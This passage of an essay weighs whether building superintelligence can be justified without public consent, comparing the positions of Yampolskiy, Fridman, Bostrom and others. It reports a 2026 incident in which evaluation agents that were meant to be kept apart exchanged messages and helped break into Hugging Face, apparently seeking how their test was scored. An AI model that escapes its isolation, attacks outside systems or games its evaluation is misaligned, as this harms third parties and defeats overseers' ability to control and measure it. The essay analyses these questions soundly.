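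Seven of the conditions limit harm. The experiment should go ahead only if there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. The people in charge should monitor the effects, contain the hazards, expand gradually, and be able and willing to change course or stop. They should also avoid locking society into the technology or weakening its resilience. Two more conditions require a reasonable prospect of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility. Four protect autonomy. The people exposed should be informed, have influence over the experiment and be able to leave it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. The last three concern justice. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly, and any harm should be reversible or at least compensated.

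Current AI meets this test only in part. A company can switch off a model overnight if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't get the copies back once it has published the model for download. People can stop using a chatbot, but they can't easily avoid the essays and legal briefs that others write with it. No legislature approved ChatGPT before its release in 2022.

A superintelligence of the kind Yampolskiy describes would do much worse on van de Poel's conditions, because nobody could contain it, stop it, withdraw from it or reverse its harm. The conditions therefore give him a strong case against building one, even without his claim that nobody could understand it well enough to consent.

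Most of these critics propose remedies that would let people one day give permission for a different AI design. Bengio's evaluators could approve a system, and the signatories of the 2025 statement would lift their prohibition if scientists and the public were persuaded. One signatory, the actor Stephen Fry, sounded more like Yampolskiy when he said that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control." If so, scientists could never truthfully declare it controllable, and the prohibition he endorsed would never end. Yampolskiy asks for a permanent ban, and on his argument even a unanimous vote could not justify lifting it.

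| Who | What is missing | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Oversight | Independent evaluators, treaties and a coalition of countries |
| Signatories of the 2025 statement | Safety and public consent | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Russell | Safety | Adequate safety measures before development |
| Taylor | Oversight | A wider definition of experimentation, with developers accountable to regulators |
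| Yampolskiy | Consent, which he thinks nobody can validly give | A permanent ban on general superintelligence |

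## Replies: ordinary risk, gradual release and the cost of not building

Few of Yampolskiy's opponents have replied to his argument about consent. Lex Fridman did so in their 2024 interview. The philosopher Nick Bostrom names Yampolskiy in a 2026 paper, but disputes a different comparison he makes. The philosophers of risk and the defenders of gradual release were writing about other questions, though much of what they say applies to his argument.

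### Ordinary risk

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy asked Fridman to imagine a world without cars, in which someone invents one and says it is awesome but will kill 100,000 Americans a year. He asked whether anyone would deploy it. Fridman put the real number at 30,000 to 40,000 and said most people would accept that because cars do so much for the economy and daily life. He added that cars had frightened people when they were new. Yampolskiy then said that AI might bring in $10 trillion, but nobody can say how many people it would kill, so nobody can judge whether the benefit is worth the deaths.

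The car is an awkward example for Yampolskiy's argument. By his own account, society adopted it slowly, and nobody in 1900 could have predicted the suburbs, the smog or the yearly death toll. Nobody asked pedestrians for their consent. If people can consent only to what they comprehend, then the car was also an experiment that nobody could have consented to. Most people would sooner reject that condition than conclude that Henry Ford did something gravely wrong by selling cars.

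In *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call the difficulty with such a rule the "problem of paralysis." Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. A man who fries fish in an apartment building might burn down his neighbor's home, and a woman with a cold who takes the bus might infect someone frail. If everyone had a right against all such risks, nobody could cook or take the bus.

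Asking permission would not help, because a rule that requires everyone's consent would forbid even a superintelligence that was certain to be harmless. If only one person in a hundred million refused, eighty of the world's eight billion people could each stop everyone else. About a quarter of humanity is also under fifteen, too young to give valid consent to most things.

Stockholm University credits the American philosopher Robert Nozick as the first to discuss the role of risk in moral rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he could find no principled way to say how small a chance of harm must be before people may impose it on others. One option he considered was to let them take the risk as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two other solutions. The first sets a threshold, so that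 only risks above it violate anyone's rights. The second keeps the right but lets a good enough reason override it.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian who never drives, for example, still benefits from traffic because trucks deliver food and ambulances carry the sick. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), Hansson distinguishes conventional risk analysis, which compares everyone's combined benefits with their combined risks, from the stricter standard in medical ethics, which considers whether the balance is reasonable for each person in a trial. Yampolskiy takes his vocabulary from medicine, while Fridman reasons about cars in the conventional way, which explains some of their disagreement.

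Public decisions usually rely on collective authorization instead of unanimous consent, meaning that a vote, a law or a public body gives permission for a whole population. A speed limit set by a legislature applies even to people who voted for the other party. Similarly, since 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration has let researchers test some emergency treatments on patients who are unconscious and cannot consent. The existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the new one must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit, and the researchers must consult the community and publish their plans beforehand. So Yampolskiy's premise that an experiment on people is ethical only with their informed consent is too strong even for medicine.

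Yampolskiy's best answer is that extinction is irreversible. Voters can change a speed limit they regret, but they could not undo the release of a superintelligence that had already killed them, and no one would be left to pay or receive Nozick's compensation. Also, no legislature represents all eight billion people.

This is a strong answer, but it is mostly about the size of the risk. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. That would have been as universal and irreversible as anything Yampolskiy describes. CERN, the laboratory which runs the collider, did not ask humanity for permission. Its physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. If any possibility of extinction required everyone's consent,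 the physicists wronged everyone alive by switching the collider on, which is hard to believe.

Consent matters more when experts disagree about the size of the risk, as Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun do. A company that builds superintelligence anyway is risking everyone else's lives on its own estimate, and it profits from going ahead. People can reasonably object even if the estimate later proves correct.

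### Gradual release

Fridman also doubted that people would have to decide in ignorance. He accepted that it would be a problem if AI went from predictable to unpredictable very quickly, but saw no reason to expect that. He argued that someone who has used GPT-4 has some idea of what GPT-5 will be like, and that a system that helps people write emails does not turn in a single step into one that destroys civilization. People should therefore be able to foresee the kinds of danger, if not the exact dangers, and build defenses in time.

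OpenAI has long defended its releases in a similar way. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people time to try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulations, while developers learn from what goes wrong. He said the balance of benefits and risks might shift as the systems became more powerful, and that the company would then change its plans. OpenAI restated its position in 2025 in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*, where it described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and argued that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

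Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a broader reason to expect that there will be time to learn. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting them. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work before they can use a new tool. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to rearrange the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with the riskiest uses coming last. They want governments to make society more resilient and warn against policies meant to restrict AI to a few trusted developers.

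If this is right, it answers Yampolskiy's point about comprehension fairly well, because gradual release would give AI the kind of track record that anesthetics already have. But early users would supply that record for everyone else, and their own consent is weak. Yampolskiy (2021) points out in *AI Risk Skepticism* that people who install software typically click "Agree" on terms that free the developer of all responsibility.

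Yampolskiy's main objection is still that a model might become dangerous before anyone tests it. In the 2021 paper he conceded that nobody knows how fast AI will reach superintelligence, but thought it wise to prepare for the worst case. He also told Fridman that early results may not be trustworthy, because a new model may be like a child, not very capable when it leaves the laboratory but able to learn from the world and become much more dangerous.

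He also doubts that people would act on what they learned. If a company releases three models and nothing terrible happens, it will feel entitled to release the fourth. He thinks small accidents wouldn't help either, because they work like vaccines. If an AI accident killed twelve people, everybody would notice that smoking kills far more, and the research would continue.

Events in July 2026 partly tested both sides' arguments. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could exploit software flaws and had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

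Hugging Face could not withdraw from a test it did not know about. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in by itself, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own evaluation until days later. So OpenAI had trouble learning from its experiment even while it was running.

The break-in also exposes a gap in the case for gradual release. One of the models involved was internal, and the agents were being evaluated, so a slower release schedule would not have protected Hugging Face. Slow adoption would not have helped either, since the harm reached a company that had not adopted the system.

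Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, and people did learn from it. OpenAI let investigators from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine more than a thousand records of what the agents had done. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company promised to slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Yampolskiy told Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification that at least two labs had taken "a couple weeks off" from cutting-edge development, which is slightly more than his vaccine theory would predict.

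Open release may also have helped the victim, Hugging Face. Emad Mostaque, who gave away the image generator Stable Diffusion, debated Yampolskiy on *Into the Impossible*, a podcast hosted by the physicist Brian Keating. In the episode, *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque said that Hugging Face had defended itself with GLM, an openly available Chinese model, because the leading labs restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy replied to the general case for open release, saying it would give every psychopath an "intelligence weapon". Both could be right, since a model that helps a defender can later help an attacker.

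California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for a harm or danger to the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he called the hack one of "80 known incidents." OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem. That may be a fair objection to being singled out, but it is unlikely to reassure people who never agreed to the risk.

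The suit resembles collective authorization in reverse, because an elected official is refusing consent on behalf of the public without having to show that each Californian objects. However, it comes after the event, and Yampolskiy worries about an event that would leave no one to bring a suit.

### The cost of not building

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and they did not consent to that either. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) bases its case on these deaths. Yampolskiy co-wrote a 2023 article that called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares building it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will soon die without it.

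His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

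(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The cutoff is so high because the model assumes superintelligence would greatly extend life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would fall to 33%. The model also counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. At Yampolskiy's figure of 99%, people could expect an average of 14 more years with superintelligence and 40 without it, so even Bostrom's arithmetic would favor never building it.

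Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks it, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk today is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, so that r is about 0.105. The best wait is then a little over nine years, and the launch would still carry a 19% chance of killing everyone.

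That wait is probably too short. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of humanity a year, because most people die old. The model therefore overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. With the lower rate, the formula gives a wait of nearly twenty years. The people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the right wait is somewhere between the two.

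Bostrom tries many refinements. One allows for the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, and this lengthens the waits somewhat. His rough practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once there is a real system to study, but Yampolskiy thinks that by then it may be too late. Bostrom says his analysis does not settle any particular policy, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers against "fixating too much" on the numbers.

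A more basic problem with the surgery comparison is that a heart patient decides for himself. He can refuse the operation if he thinks the surgeon is reckless, and if he dies, no other patient is harmed. Superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but his results show why it matters. He finds that the best launch date differs from person to person, since the old and the sick have less to lose by hurrying than the young and healthy. There can be only one launch, so whoever picks the date overrides many people.

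People do not always want the option that is best for them under the model. The statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and so probably has fewer than the 40 years left that Bostrom assumes, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

Still, a ban would also override some people's wishes. A woman dying of cancer might accept a 19% risk for a chance at a cure, and a permanent ban would take that chance away without asking her. Banning AI and releasing it are not quite equal, though, because under a ban the disease kills her, not the people who declined to build a dangerous machine. Doctors sometimes give dying patients untested drugs, but only because the drugs endanger nobody else. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as moving work into secret military programs or leading governments to build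 oppressive surveillance systems to enforce the ban. Those harms would also fall on people who had not agreed to them.

Yampolskiy replies that people can have most of the benefits without the gamble. On The Great Simplification, he suggested that developers train models for a single problem instead of on all available data. A model trained only on protein folding would not drive cars or play chess, and a human scientist would use it to look for cures. He also argued that narrow tools are easier to test. A tester can check that a flight-booking program never schedules a departure after the date the traveler has to arrive, but nobody can write comparable checks for a machine that does new physics.

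In the debate with Mostaque, Yampolskiy said that narrow systems could probably keep "90% or more" of the benefits. He gave no calculation, and the figure is hard to assess because the remaining tenth might include the cure for aging that Bostrom's result depends on. But Bostrom's paper gives some support for relying on narrow systems. He writes that if an anti-aging treatment came from medicine or more limited AI, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. In one of his examples, confidence that age-related decline would soon drop by 90% might justify a delay of 50 years.

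Mostaque offered little opposition to Yampolskiy's argument. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 50%, and told Keating he would press a hypothetical button that permanently paused the training of the most advanced models. But he disagreed about whether anyone can stop the technology, because models he already considers dangerous need relatively little computing power. "It's coming anyway," he said. He agreed that most jobs do not need a polymath, but thought developers had needed general models to reach the present level of ability, which suggests that narrow tools would be worse if general models had never been built.

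Yampolskiy then asked whether the systems Mostaque is building, which are meant to work as competent civil servants, doctors and lawyers, were general superintelligences or narrow tools. Mostaque said they were narrow, and Yampolskiy replied, "God bless you." But a civil servant may handle a flood one week and a tax dispute the next, and a machine that could do the same would be much more general than one that folds proteins.
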